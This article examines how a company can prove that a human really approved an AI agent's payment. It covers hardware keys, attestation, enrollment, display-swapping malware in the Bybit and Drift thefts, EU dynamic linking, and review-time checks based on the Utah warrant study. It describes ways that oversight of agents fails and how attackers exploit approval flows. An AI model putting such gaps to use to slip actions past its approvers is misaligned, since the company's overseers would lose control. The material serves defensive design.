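The flags are only as reliable as the authenticator that sets them. Software on an ordinary laptop can follow the WebAuthn protocol, keep its private key in a file, and set the flags for a touch and a fingerprint when nobody is near the machine. The signature will still be valid, and if the company accepted this software as an authenticator at enrollment, nothing in later approvals will reveal the mistake.

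Attestation at enrollment is the main protection. Once the company knows that the key is in a genuine device of a known model, it can look up how that model handles PINs and touches. The model number alone isn't enough, because every device of the same model shares it, and W3C warns that it isn't provably authentic without attestation.

The drawbacks of attestation are mostly practical. The company has to keep a list of acceptable models, and employees may not be able to use the phones they already own. Attestation also reveals what device a person has, a reasonable privacy concern for a shop's customers but a weak one for a manager using a company-bought security key. It works less well for synced passkeys because it describes the device that created the key, and a different device may sign the payment.

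Attestation evidence seems worth the trouble for approvals of around $500,000. But W3C lists keeping the attestation data as optional, and if a company checks the data and then discards it, the auditor has only the company's word. To repeat the check later, the auditor needs both the attestation and the browser's data from the enrollment.

### The same screen or a separate channel

The manager can approve the transfer on the laptop where the invoice is open, or the company can send the request to another device using Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID Foundation standard for this purpose.

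Kaul describes how IBM, Yubico and the identity company Auth0 combine their products in this way. An IBM agent proposes the transfer, and a policy engine determines whether it needs human approval, for example because the amount is above a threshold or the supplier is new. If so, Auth0 uses CIBA to send the details to the authorized manager, who can approve or reject the transfer. For high-risk actions, the manager must also tap a YubiKey.

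A separate channel suits agents because the manager is usually somewhere else when the agent needs an answer. It also means that an attacker who controls the computer where the request began doesn't automatically control the device that shows it to the manager. But the invoice and the contract are on the laptop, and a manager who gets the request on a phone away from the desk doesn't have them. Sending high-value requests to a second device and asking the manager to approve them at a desk would combine the security of a separate device with access to the documents, but approval would take longer.

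CIBA doesn't by itself produce the manager's signature on the transfer. Schrock describes it as "authentication-layer approval", and the agent's software learns the outcome from Auth0. What an auditor can later prove depends on the challenge that the YubiKey signed, which Kaul doesn't specify. If the challenge contained the hash of the transfer, the auditor can verify directly that the manager's key signed the $500,000 transfer. If the challenge was random, as in an ordinary login, the signature shows only that someone used the key. Auth0's logs would then have to link that login to the transfer, although Kaul writes that human authorization must be "enforced cryptographically, not simply recorded in logs".

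### YubiKey 5.8 and "human intent"

Yubico released version 5.8 of the YubiKey's firmware, its built-in software, on 21 July 2026. It supports CTAP 2.3, a new version of the protocol computers use to communicate with authenticators. It includes a preview of an extension for signing data directly, without presenting it as a login challenge. Yubico's *5.8 Firmware Specifics* lists "agentic approval" among the uses.

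According to Yubico's *Signing Extension Preview*, the user touches the YubiKey once to create a starting key. The company can then derive any number of new public keys from it without the device, and the YubiKey signs with the matching private keys, one touch for each signature. Yubico's *Security key capabilities* says any standard software for the signature method can verify these signatures. The extension is not part of the finished WebAuthn standard. The blog self-issued (2026) describes it as a proposal that uses a different key from the WebAuthn login key.

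Direct signing would spare a verifier from unpacking a WebAuthn response. However, the raw signature comes without the web address or the flags, so the company should archive those separately. The derived keys are deliberately unlinkable, meaning outsiders can't tell that two of them belong to the same YubiKey. This protects privacy, but the company then needs a reliable record of which derived keys belong to the manager.

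The marketing goes much further. Yubico announced the firmware with a call for "dynamic verification of human intent", and its product page, *YubiKey 5.8*, offers to anchor AI actions in "verified human intent". An article on the FIDO Alliance website says that a touch to log in proves who someone is, while a touch to approve an agent's database change proves "that a human consciously authorized that specific action, right now".

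"That specific action" is fair if the signed data includes the hash of the action, and "right now" is roughly true if the request contains a new random number and the system checks it promptly. But nothing in the signed data corresponds to "consciously authorized." Whether the device is approving a database change through the WebAuthn challenge or logging someone in, it checks for a touch and signs a hash, which YubiKeys could do before version 5.8.

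Kaul makes more specific claims about the tap, which are easier to test:

| Kaul's claim | What the signed data supports |
|---|---|
| "The approving individual is physically present" | Someone touched the authenticator |
| The authorization "cannot be replayed" | True only if the receiving system refuses a number it has already accepted |
| It cannot be "remotely manipulated" | Malware can't supply the touch, but it may be able to change the request before the hash |
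| The approval is "tied to a specific verified identity" | The approval is tied to a key, and enrollment ties the key to a name |

Kaul also says that the arrangement provides "non-repudiation", meaning clear proof that a specific, verified human authorized the action, which that person can't plausibly deny later. But a manager who wants to disown a disastrous payment can claim that a colleague borrowed the key, and the signature can't disprove this. A manager whose key really was borrowed can't use the signature to prove it either. Schrock is more cautious and leaves legal non-repudiation out of the draft's scope.

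### Enrollment

During enrollment, the company decides that a public key belongs to a particular person. Schrock calls the resulting list the approver directory. Each entry contains an approver's identifier, public key, key type and roles, and the dates between which the key is valid. When the manager gets a new key, the company adds an entry and ends the old one, so an auditor can see which key was valid on the day of the transfer.

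Schrock states that a receipt doesn't by itself "prove that the holder of that identifier is a particular natural person". Whoever runs the directory asserts that connection. Schrock later narrowed the draft's claim about who had approved an action. In the July 2026 version, Schrock wrote that a verifier could confirm that "an authorized human" had approved an action exactly once. In the version of 16 August, Schrock claimed that an "enrolled approver key" had signed it, and left single use to the system that carries out the action. The cryptography of the signature was essentially the same in both versions, so Schrock had claimed more in July than the design could deliver.

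Enrollment can give the wrong person control of a key even if the cryptography is sound. In one of W3C's examples, an employer mails a preconfigured security key to an employee and sends a temporary PIN separately, perhaps by text message. Sending them separately is sensible, but someone who opens a manager's mail and can see the manager's phone, as an assistant might well do, may get both. Every later signature from the key would then verify under the manager's name.

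An attacker might also persuade the help desk to replace a "lost" key. The FIDO Alliance's website carries a Security Boulevard headline about attackers who are "enrolling their own" passkeys because they can't steal existing ones. A headline is weak evidence of how often this happens, but the method makes sense because enrolling a new key is probably far easier than extracting an old one from a chip.

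The company that supplies the approval software could also add false entries. It can't forge the manager's signature, but if it controls the directory, it can create a key and list it under the manager's name. Schrock therefore requires the customer to sign the directory with its own key. If the customer delegates the job to the supplier, one of the customer's administrators or a group of existing approvers must sign each new entry. Schrock treats a directory signed only by the supplier as no better than the supplier's word, however good the approvers' own devices are.

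Schrock has computer-checked proofs for parts of the design, including the rule that nobody can approve a request they made themselves. The proofs don't cover the directory or the use of the hash as a WebAuthn challenge. No proof could establish that the person at the enrollment desk was the finance manager. That takes an identity check, ideally in person and by someone who knows the manager, with a record of who did the check and what they looked at. Telling the manager about every new key through an address the company already had would also help, as would waiting a day or two before a new key can approve large payments.

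### When somebody else taps

Requiring a PIN doesn't help if the manager goes on holiday and leaves both the security key and the PIN with an assistant. If the assistant then approves the $500,000 transfer, checking the signature, the flags and the attestation won't reveal that someone other than the manager approved it.

Evidence from outside the approval record might show whether the manager personally gave the approval. The auditor can compare approvals with the holiday calendar, or with the times when the manager was on a plane or chairing a meeting. The network address may show that the approval came from the assistant's computer. None of this is conclusive, since people do approve payments while on holiday, but twenty approvals from an office that the manager hadn't entered for two weeks would need an explanation. The company has to keep these records separately, and in some countries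 it must first consider employees' privacy.

Other kinds of misuse leave different traces:

| What happened | What an auditor might notice |
|---|---|
| A colleague borrowed a key that needs only a touch | The flag for user verification is off |
| Several people share a PIN | Approvals at all hours, or from more places than one person could reach |
| One person holds the keys of two approvers | Both approvals come from one computer, seconds apart |
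| An impostor enrolled a new key | A replacement key approves a large payment soon after enrollment |
| Someone copied the key | The counter fails to rise |

One person holding two keys matters because companies often require two approvers for large payments. Software can require the two names to differ from each other and from the agent's. But Schrock acknowledges in the July draft that this doesn't prevent collusion, coercion or one person controlling several enrolled identities.

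Sometimes the manager reads the contract, decides to pay and phones an assistant to say "approve it for me". The manager has then made the decision, perhaps after careful thought, and the assistant has only supplied the touch. The company should still forbid the practice, because its records would look the same if the manager had never phoned.

People often lend keys because work has to continue while the boss is away, so a rule against lending will probably fail unless there is another way to get a payment approved. The company can give the assistant a separate key and authority to approve only certain payments, such as those to existing suppliers up to a set amount. Schrock's draft allows such delegation, provided that the delegate never has more authority than the person who delegated it and the approval record includes the delegation. The auditor would then see the assistant's name on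 the payments the assistant approved.

For the transfer to Vendor X, suppose that every check succeeds, the attestation is on file, and the verifier trusts the company's directory and the payment system's records. With the date and times from Schrock's example, the verifier may assert:

> "Between 17:21:05 and 17:25:02 UTC on 9 June 2026, the private key that the company had enrolled for its finance manager signed this exact request to pay $500,000 to Vendor X, and the authenticator holding that key reported a touch and a successful PIN or biometric check."

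## Tying the signature to what the approver was shown

Even if every check on the $500,000 transfer succeeds, the manager may have seen a different payment, because a security key without a screen relies on the laptop to show what the key is signing.

*FIDO2 With Two Displays* (Hackenjos, Wagner and colleagues, 2022) describes how malware can trick online banking customers into confirming payments they never saw. A customer enters a payment, and the malware sends the bank a different one. When the bank asks for confirmation, the malware shows the customer the original payment, then uses the customer's confirmation for the payment it sent. Banking malware such as ZeuS and SpyEye did this extensively, and the method also works against passkeys and security keys. WebAuthn once included a feature for confirming individual transactions, but W3C had removed it by 2022.

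### What you see is what you sign

According to Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?*, the cryptographers Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen, the company's founder and technology chief, named the missing requirement "what you see is what you sign" in 1998. They meant that the text on the signer's screen is demonstrably authentic and that the signer can't sign a document somebody has tampered with. Another early design, *What You See is What Gets Signed*, promises to place people's signatures "only on the document they can see".

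Taken literally, nobody can meet this requirement. Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, call the slogan "intrinsically wrong" because a signer never sees the bits of a document, only one of many possible representations of them. That may sound pedantic, but it helps in working out what to ask of an approval screen. Write *R*(*m*) for what the screen shows when the data is *m*. A useful screen has to meet two conditions:

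The screen shows *R*(*m*) for the same *m* that the key signs.

If *R*(*m*) = *R*(*m*′), the difference between *m* and *m*′ doesn't matter to the approver.

Malware that swaps the payment breaks the first condition. A careless designer can break the second without malware, for example with a screen that shows "$500,000 to Vendor X" but not the account number. The approver then can't tell a payment to the vendor from a payment to a thief using the vendor's name.

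A screen that displayed the raw data as a long string of letters and digits would satisfy both conditions, but the manager couldn't read it. Signing based on such a screen is blind signing, just as it is when the device shows nothing.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Fortune (2025) called it the biggest theft in the industry's history. Bybit kept the coins in an offline, or "cold", wallet, and several people had to sign before anything could leave it. They reviewed transactions on a website run by the company Safe and signed them with Ledger devices. A Ledger is a hardware wallet, a small cryptocurrency authenticator with its own screen.

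The signers believed they were approving a routine transfer to a "warm" wallet. In a livestream two hours after the theft, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said every signer had seen the correct address and transaction data on Safe's page, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*. The data that reached the Ledger was different, so their valid signatures approved the thieves' transaction instead. That transaction changed the program that controlled the wallet, which let the thieves empty it.

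Zhou was the last to sign. Benzinga's *Bybit Founder Says $1.4B ETH Hack May Stem From Safe Wallet Compromise* quotes Zhou on the web address: "It was a normal URL." Zhou had double-checked the address, and it was Safe's. But according to CertiK, Zhou did not check the data on the Ledger, the only device in the procedure that had received the real transaction.

It isn't clear how much a closer look would have helped. For complex transactions, wallets often show addresses and codes that mean little to most people. A signer could have computed the expected hash on a separate computer and compared it with the one on the Ledger, but a 256-bit hash takes 64 characters to write out, and few people would want to check them all for a transfer they make every few weeks.

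Requiring several signers didn't help much either. According to NCC Group, after each signature the page restored the original transaction data but kept the signature on the altered data, so the next signer saw the ordinary transfer again. Several signers give good protection if they view the request in different ways, but these signers all relied on one page. Someone could have detected the mismatch before the second signature by using a clean computer to hash the transfer shown on the page and check the first signature against that hash.

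Bybit and Safe largely agreed about who was at fault. *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025) reports that the forensic firm Sygnia traced the altered page to Safe's cloud storage. Both companies' reports concluded that nobody had broken into Bybit's own systems. Safe rebuilt its infrastructure, urged users to be more careful when signing, and promised to lead an industry effort to make transactions easier to verify. CryptoSlate's *Bybit exploit tied to Safe developer machine vulnerability* also reports that Hasu, the strategy lead at the blockchain research company Flashbots, was less willing to clear Bybit of blame.

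Hasu seems right to object. Safe was responsible for the web page that showed the wrong information. But Bybit chose the procedure for approving transfers from a wallet holding over a billion dollars, and that procedure let signers trust a single web page and ignore their signing devices. Bybit's computers weren't compromised, but that doesn't make the procedure adequate.

### Drift and approvals that stay valid

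An accurate display would not have been enough to protect Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain. Drift lost about $280 million on 1 April 2026, as Garcia (2026) reported for Fortune. A five-person "Security Council" controlled the platform's administrative powers and could transfer them with two signatures.

An ordinary Solana transaction includes a recent reference number from the blockchain, and it becomes invalid if nobody submits it before that number expires, after about 60 to 90 seconds (BlockEden.xyz, 2026). Solana also offers "durable nonces", which replace that number with one that doesn't expire. They have legitimate uses, such as signing on an offline computer or collecting signatures from several people.

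Two council members signed transactions of this kind in advance, apparently believing they were routine administration. The attacker kept the signed transactions and used them when everything else was ready. According to BlockSec, the takeover then needed only two transactions in quick succession.

BlockSec wrote before Drift had published a full account, and attributes the signatures to phishing or misleading requests, so the council members may also have had a display problem. But even if their screens had been accurate and they had made a mistake, the approvals would still have been usable weeks later. With ordinary expiry, the attacker would have needed two members to sign within about a minute of each other, and would have had to use the approvals immediately. That would probably have been much harder, though not impossible.

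Freshness matters even when nobody is attacking. Suppose the manager approves the transfer to Vendor X on Monday, but a technical fault delays the invoice agent and it sends the payment three weeks later. By then the vendor may have gone bankrupt, or the company may have paid another way, so the circumstances in which the manager approved the payment may no longer hold.

An expiry time is a simple remedy, but it has to be inside the signed data, as it is in Schrock's format, and the system that carries out the payment has to reject expired approvals. It would be unwise to rely on approvers to notice a missing or overly long expiry time. Qin and Duan (2026), in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, surveyed 50 wallet users, most of them experienced. Seventy-eight percent said they check the amount of a transaction and 71% the recipient's address, but few check when it expires.

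If an approver needs five minutes to review a payment but the request expires after 90 seconds, they can approve it in time only by rubber-stamping it. The company can avoid this by letting approvers read the request for as long as they like and starting the time limit only when they are ready to sign. If two approvers work in different time zones, a limit of a few hours may be unavoidable. They should then be able to see which of their approvals are still unused and withdraw them.

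### The European payment rule

European law already requires something close to "what you see is what you sign" for electronic payments. *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication* sets out the rule, known as dynamic linking. When a payer confirms a payment, the bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The code that confirms the payment must be specific to both, so that changing either makes the code invalid. The bank must also protect the integrity of the information it displays to the payer.

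In the invoice example, this is the hash of the request plus a duty to display two of its fields truthfully. Those are probably the right two for a payment. For other agent actions, such as deleting a database or changing someone's access rights, the company has to work out for itself which fields would change a careful person's mind.

The rule is less demanding about whether anyone reads the display. A payroll run or a batch of invoices may contain thousands of payees, and Malta's central bank asked whether the code has to cover all of them. The European Banking Authority's *Dynamic Linking for batch payments* says that it does, and that adding, deleting or altering any account number must make the code invalid. Someone else asked whether the payer must be made aware of every payee, and the Authority's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions* says the payer should be able to check the list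 "should the payer wish to do so". So the bank has to protect all the account numbers and let the payer inspect them, but the payer doesn't have to look at any of them.

The rule also doesn't guarantee that the screen shows the customer the real payment. Many banks have replaced card readers, which had their own small displays, with phone apps because customers disliked carrying another device. Hackenjos and colleagues point out that a phone is far easier to infect than a card reader. An attacker who controls the phone and knows the customer's password can start a payment from another computer and confirm it on the phone without the customer seeing anything.

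Hackenjos and colleagues propose having the user verify the payment on two devices, so that an attacker has to control both to get a false payment through. If each device had a 1% chance of infection and the two were independent, the chance that both were infected would be one in 10,000. In practice they are less independent, since the same person opens the same attachments on both. The researchers checked the protocol with Tamarin, a tool for proving security properties, but the protection still depends on the user comparing the details on the two screens.

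The Council of the EU adopted its position on replacement rules on 29 October 2026, by 27 votes to none, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). Mondaq explains, based on the compromise text, that most of the new regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force. A company setting up approvals now should therefore plan for the existing rule until at least the second half of 2028.

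### Readable descriptions

A hardware wallet can show its owner the true transaction, as Bybit's Ledgers might have done, but this is useful only if the owner can understand it. Qin and Duan tested whether plain descriptions help. They built a simulated wallet and gave one group an ordinary signing screen, with the codes and fields that wallets typically show. The other group also saw a sentence such as "You are granting Uniswap permission to spend up to 100 USDC on your behalf", along with a green, yellow or red risk label. Everyone decided whether to sign six requests:

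| Request | Risk | Signed, ordinary screen | Signed, with description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in to a marketplace | Low | 61.5% | 86.3% |
| Create a digital collectible | Low | 57.7% | 92.2% |
| Vote | Medium | 69.2% | 66.7% |
| Move or swap tokens | Medium | 73.1% | 51.0% |
| Give unlimited permission to spend | High | 36.5% | 9.8% |
| Phishing request | High | 32.7% | 17.7% |

The descriptions seem to have helped people tell requests apart, since they signed more of the harmless ones and fewer of the dangerous ones. That is better than if they had just become more cautious about everything. Still, about one person in ten granted unlimited spending permission with a red warning on the screen, and more than one in six signed the phishing request.

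Qin and Duan give a total of 128 participants, but their percentages fit groups of 52 and 51, and they report 103 people for some of their statistical tests. With groups of that size, the improvement for unlimited permission is very unlikely to be due to chance. The improvement for phishing (from 17 people to nine) is less certain, because a gap that large would appear about 8% of the time even if the descriptions made no difference. Participants also had no real money at stake.

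The coloured risk labels may have influenced participants more than the sentences explaining what a signature would do. In their written comments, 48 participants mentioned the labels and 12 mentioned the explanations. This matters for the invoice agent because software can recognize an unlimited spending permission and mark it red, but a payment to a fraudster's account can look ordinary and get a reassuring green label. "If it ever got something wrong, that would be worse than no explanation," one participant said of the explanations.

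Qin and Duan's descriptions also appeared in a browser. At Bybit, the altered page could have displayed a clear description of a transaction other than the one being signed. To protect against that kind of attack, the signing device has to produce the description from the data it is about to sign, or check a description from elsewhere against that data. If the laptop writes the description and the wallet only displays it, malware on the laptop can supply a false one.

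### A confirmation screen outside the main operating system

Phones have good screens, so one solution is to let a protected part of the phone briefly take over the screen. Danisevskis (2018) announced Google's version, introduced with Android 9, in *Android Protected Confirmation*. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Protected Confirmation*, the confirmation screen and the software that controls the signing key both run in the phone's trusted execution environment. This should therefore work even if malware has taken over Android itself.

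Android Developers' *Android Protected Confirmation* gives the steps. For the transfer to Vendor X they would go like this:

1. The phone creates a key that can sign only text that someone has confirmed on the protected screen. Attestation certifies this restriction, and the company enrolls the key.
2. The company's server sends a random number for this payment.
3. The protected screen shows the text, for example "Send $500,000 to Vendor X, account ending 4417?"
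4. The manager accepts, and the key signs the text together with the random number.
5. The server checks the signature, the attestation, the random number and the text before it releases the money.

Other details make it harder to trick someone into accepting. No notification may cover the text, and the screen can't rotate, since rotation could help an attacker mislead people about the buttons. According to the Android Open Source Project, the screen must also ignore all input for at least one second, so that a person who is typing when it appears doesn't accept by accident. This minimum delay is too short for someone to read an invoice.

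Only the text shown to the approver counts as approved. An app can attach extra data, which the key also signs, but the Android Developers documentation warns companies never to assume that this data matches the text. If the account number were only in the extra data, the signature would cover it even though the manager hadn't seen it. The documentation's sample prompt asks someone to send $500 to "Jordan" and gives no account number. That is fine for a programming example, but if a company copied it, an approver who dealt with two Jordans couldn't tell from the protected screen which one would be paid.

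Android Protected Confirmation has had a poor reception. An undated code change, the Android Open Source Project's *Deprecating the aidl for Android Protected Confirmation*, set out to retire it because phone makers had to write and maintain a lot of device-specific code and few app developers used it. The change also acknowledged that the more common alternatives are less secure. A later change, which appears in OmniROM's *Revert "Deprecating the aidl for Android Protected Confirmation"*, undid this as an "inadvertent partial deprecation". That wording doesn't suggest that these problems had gone away.

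Android Developers' *ConfirmationPrompt*, updated in February 2026, still documents the feature with no notice of retirement, but warns that the necessary hardware may be missing. The screen may also be unavailable while accessibility services are running, which could exclude an approver who depends on a screen reader. A Chinese-language post, *Google 居然默默砍了 Android 內建的安全交易保護機制,因為都沒其他人想採納* (2024), reported that Google's Pixel was the only brand that supported the feature as of 2023. A company that buys its managers' phones could test whether a particular model works, but designing a whole approval system around the feature would be risky. A second device with its own display would be a sensible fallback.

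### Attesting the approval software

Protected Confirmation combines an attestation about the key and the conditions under which it signs with a signature on the particular text. A company that writes its own approval software can try to get similar evidence by running the software in a trusted execution environment and having the hardware attest to the code.

For this to work, the company needs a list of hashes of the program versions that a competent person has reviewed. Every update changes the hash, so each new version needs its own entry. If the person who maintains the list adds each new hash just because the developers ask for it, the company is rubber-stamping software releases instead of payments.

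If the attested code runs on a server, the attestation shows that the server sent a truthful page, but malware on the manager's laptop can still alter the page when it arrives. At Bybit, the website delivered altered code, so a device that signed only if the page matched a reviewed version might have prevented the theft. If the laptop is infected, that check has to run somewhere the malware can't reach, which is why to put both the screen and the key inside the phone.

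An auditor reviewing the approval a year later will want to reconstruct the screen. A hash of the program isn't enough unless the company has kept the program, and even then the language setting or window width may have affected what was visible. It is simpler to include the exact text the approver saw in the signed data. Android Developers recommend that the server generate the expected text with the same code as the phone and compare it with the phone's text, which catches differences before the payment goes out.

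### How often people notice a wrong detail

Even when the display is accurate, the approver has to notice that the account number is wrong. Researchers at Queensland University of Technology tested this with a simulated online bank. When participants made a transfer, the bank texted them the account number it had received and a code to confirm the payment. In some transfers, the researchers changed the account number, as malware on the computer might. The text message showed the altered number, so participants could have caught the fraud by comparing it with the number they intended to pay.

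Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang report in *Display Security for Online Transactions* that 21% of the attacks succeeded when half the digits had changed, and 61% when only one digit out of eight had changed. The university's announcement, *Human error puts online banking security at risk* (2007), gives the same percentages but says that the obvious attacks changed five or more digits. Neither gives the number of participants, so it is hard to say how precise the figures are.

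If malware infects only the computer in the two-device scheme, the protocol works as intended and the second screen accurately shows the payment being approved. Based on the Queensland figures, between a fifth and three-fifths of the false payments would still go through.

*IntegriScreen* (2020) reports a more encouraging result. Its system uses a phone's camera to watch the computer screen and warn of unexpected changes. In a small preliminary study, users detected 51 of 56 simulated attacks on bank transfers (91%) without training in what to look for. However, the phone was supposed to warn about some of these attacks, so the 91% doesn't measure unaided attention and may reflect the value of a warning more than how carefully people read account numbers.

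Someone approving an agent's payments probably has a harder task than the participants in either study. The participants had just entered the payment themselves and knew what it should say. The manager didn't choose Vendor X's account number and has to find the invoice or the supplier's file to check it against. Real money might make the manager more careful, but approving many payments a day would have the opposite effect.

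Much of this comparing is better left to software. Alzomai and colleagues suggested having the phone photograph the computer screen, read the number and compare it with the one in the text message. In their trial with 12 people and an iPhone 3GS, 49 of 60 photographs gave usable text. Cameras have improved since then, and a company with a supplier database doesn't need a photograph at all. Its software can compare the account number with the one on file and alert the manager only if they differ. The manager can then spend the time on what the database can't show, such as why a supplier would change its bank the week before a large payment.

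According to Android's developer documentation, a signature from Protected Confirmation indicates "with very high confidence" that the user has seen the statement and agreed to it. The Queensland participants also had the true account number in front of them on a phone, and had to copy a code from the same message, but many still confirmed a payment to the wrong account. If they had used Protected Confirmation, their signatures and the attestation would still have been valid. A trusted display can prove only that the user was shown the correct text.

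## Checking whether there was time to read

Suppose the screen correctly shows the transfer to Vendor X, together with a 1,200-word explanation of the invoice, the contract and the vendor's new bank account. The manager opens it at 14:00:00 and approves it at 14:00:40. An auditor can divide the words by the review time:

implied speed = 1,200 words ÷ 40 seconds = 1,800 words a minute

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults read English nonfiction silently at 238 words a minute on average. According to the Center for Educational Progress' *Does reading speed matter?*, most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, and nobody has confirmed a speed above 800 with comprehension. Readers reached 800 only in a laboratory, where the words appeared one after another in the same spot so that readers didn't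 have to move their eyes.

| Words a minute | Time for 1,200 words |
|---|---|
| 175 (slow end of the usual range) | 6:51 |
| 238 (average) | 5:03 |
| 300 (fast end of the usual range) | 4:00 |
| 600 (scanning for particular words) | 2:00 |
| 800 (laboratory limit) | 1:30 |

A company should use the average reading speed to plan how much time approvers need, and a much higher speed to flag reviews as impossible. An approver who finishes in four minutes may be a quick reader, but one who finishes in under two has at best scanned the text, and one who finishes in under 90 seconds can't have read all of it.

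### What the test can rule out

Review time is an upper limit on reading time. A review that is too short rules out a full reading, but a long one doesn't establish that the approver read anything, as in the case of the approver who went for coffee.

A short review shows only that the manager did not read the full text during that review. The manager may have read the same explanation the day before and sent it back for a small correction. The auditor should therefore count only the words that were new to the manager, so the company has to keep earlier versions and a record of who opened them. If the contract is in a separate file, the log should show whether the manager opened it. If the manager did not open it, the auditor does not need to calculate a reading speed.

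Overlapping reviews can hide a lack of reading time. If a manager opens ten requests in ten browser tabs and approves them all 12 minutes later, each request has a review time of 12 minutes, and all ten may pass the test. The auditor should add up the new words in all ten requests and compare the total with the 12 minutes the manager actually had.

The test is also lenient because it uses the average reading speed for continuous prose. Comparing an account number with the one on an invoice takes longer than reading a sentence of the same length, and deciding whether to pay takes time too.

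### The Utah warrant study

The largest study of review times concerns judges. In Utah, a police officer who wants to search a home or a phone fills in an electronic form with a sworn statement, called an affidavit. The system alerts the judge on call, who opens the document and checks it for "probable cause", roughly enough evidence for a reasonable person to think a crime probably took place and the search will find evidence of it. The judge clicks a green thumbs-up to approve the request or a red thumbs-down to deny it.

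de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, a study in the Harvard Law Review, analyzed 33,465 of these reviews by 119 judges between March 2017 and January 2020. The timestamps came from Utah's Department of Public Safety, whose system records to the second when the officer submitted the affidavit, when the judge first opened it and when the judge decided. The texts came from the courts, which had kept only the approved ones.

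Recording when a judge opens a request gives a much better measure of the time spent reading it. The Salt Lake Tribune's *New data show Utah judges are often spending less than three minutes* (2018) describes an earlier analysis by the newspaper that could measure only the time from submission to approval. Half of the 2016 warrants took ten minutes or less by that measure, but this included the time before the judge looked at the request. After the system began recording openings too, the newspaper found that judges had approved nearly 60% of a year's warrants within three minutes of opening them.

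The Harvard study gives these review times, in minutes and seconds:

| Decision | Reviews | Fastest tenth took at most | Median | Mean without extreme outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 0:57 | 2:50 | 6:47 |
| Denied | 2,195 | 2:33 | 6:54 | 20:51 |
| Withdrawn by the officer | 1,453 | 0:30 | 6:32 | 38:04 |
| All | 33,465 | 0:57 | 3:03 | 9:03 |

Judges completed 3,684 reviews, or 11%, within 60 seconds. Excluding withdrawn requests, they approved just over 93% at the first submission and 98% in the end, compared with 90% and 97% of all requests. A high approval rate proves little by itself, since officers may rarely ask for a warrant they shouldn't get.

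Denials took more than twice as long as approvals. De Figueiredo and colleagues think that judges expect to approve a request when they open it, and finish quickly if everything looks normal. Part of the difference may be clerical, because the measured time for a denial includes giving a required reason.

The study cites researchers who observed 84 warrant proceedings in the 1980s and found a median length of two minutes and 12 seconds, so the speed isn't new or peculiar to electronic forms.

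The Utah Judiciary disputes the findings. In KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), it says it pointed out inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication, and that its own data show an average of about 12 minutes per warrant. It doesn't specify the inaccuracies. A few affidavits left open for hours raise the average a great deal, so an average of 12 minutes is compatible with a median of three, and the median is the better guide to an ordinary review. The study's own average was 22 minutes 45 seconds before the researchers removed 17 reviews of more than 60 hours each, and 9 minutes 3 seconds afterwards.

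Some of the times may be too short, which is more worrying. Some judges told the researchers that the software had logged them out mid-review and made them log in again. If that restarted the clock, the recorded time would no longer be an upper limit on the time spent reviewing. The researchers found no sign of restarts, but they admit that their version of the data probably wouldn't have shown any. A company can avoid this doubt by logging each time someone opens a request.

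### Length and complexity

The median approved affidavit had 979 words, which takes just over four minutes to read at the average speed, but the median approval took 2 minutes 50 seconds. The researchers plotted approval time against length for approved warrants, with lines for reading speeds of 350, 450, 550 and 650 words a minute. A point below a line is an affidavit approved too quickly for a judge reading at that speed to have finished it. The researchers report that a substantial share fell below even the 650-word line, and conclude that judges skimmed or only partly read at least half of the approved warrants.

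The "at least half" figure depends on the assumed reading speed. At 350 words a minute, a median affidavit takes 2 minutes 48 seconds to read, almost exactly the median approval time. Judges may well read that fast, since studies have found that law students read court opinions considerably faster than other people. At 650 words a minute, the affidavit takes 1 minute 30 seconds, and a quarter of approvals took 1 minute 37 seconds or less.

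Judges may also have good reason to skip parts of an affidavit. Each contains standard wording and an account of the officer's qualifications, known as the "hero statement". When the researchers used a language model to isolate the facts of the case, the median length was 465 words. At the average speed, those take just under two minutes to read, so a judge who went straight to the facts, the part that matters most, could read them fairly carefully within the median approval time.

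That defense doesn't work for the fastest approvals. The researchers examined 1,863 approvals that took a minute or less, excluding drunk-driving cases and resubmissions. The median review time was 43 seconds, yet these affidavits were about as long as the others, with medians of 1,008 words in total and 438 words of facts. One judge approved a nighttime no-knock raid in 46 seconds, based on nearly 2,700 words of dense facts. Reading them all in that time would require about 3,500 words a minute, more than four times the laboratory limit.

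If judges read affidavits in full, longer ones should take longer to approve. The correlation between word count and approval time was only 0.069, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Counting only the words in the facts, it was 0.066. In UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, de Figueiredo says this suggests that judges "are only doing a perfunctory reading".

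The study's fuller model points to a stronger link. In outline it is:

approval time = *a* + *b* × words + warrant traits + judge traits + date and hour + district + type of crime + error

The warrant traits include whether the affidavit had a near-identical counterpart and whether a lawyer had checked it first. The judge traits include years on the bench and earlier jobs. With all these traits in the model, *b* is about a tenth of a second per word, so 600 extra words add about a minute.

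The two results can both be right. A correlation depends on how much review times vary for other reasons as well as on how much they rise with length, and the longest approval still in the data lasted 43 hours. A few documents left open overnight can push the correlation close to zero even if most judges take longer over longer affidavits. Medians are less sensitive to this, and the study's medians by type of crime do rise with length:

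| Type of crime | Median words | Median approval time | Words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle | 659 | 1:58 | 335 |
| Property | 1,149 | 3:22 | 341 |
| Violent | 1,190 | 3:17 | 362 |
| Other | 1,403 | 3:25 | 411 |
| Vice and morals | 1,416 | 3:49 | 371 |

(The last column divides one median by the other, so it is only a rough guide to speed. The table omits drug crimes, with only 31 warrants.)

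The longest type has about twice as many words as the shortest, and judges took about twice as long over it, though perhaps those cases were also harder. Still, the near-zero correlation seems to me the weakest evidence against the judges, and the approvals within a minute the strongest. A company that runs this check on its own log should compare ranks or use logarithms of the times, so that one very long time, such as from a browser tab left open, doesn't distort the result.

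### Differences between judges

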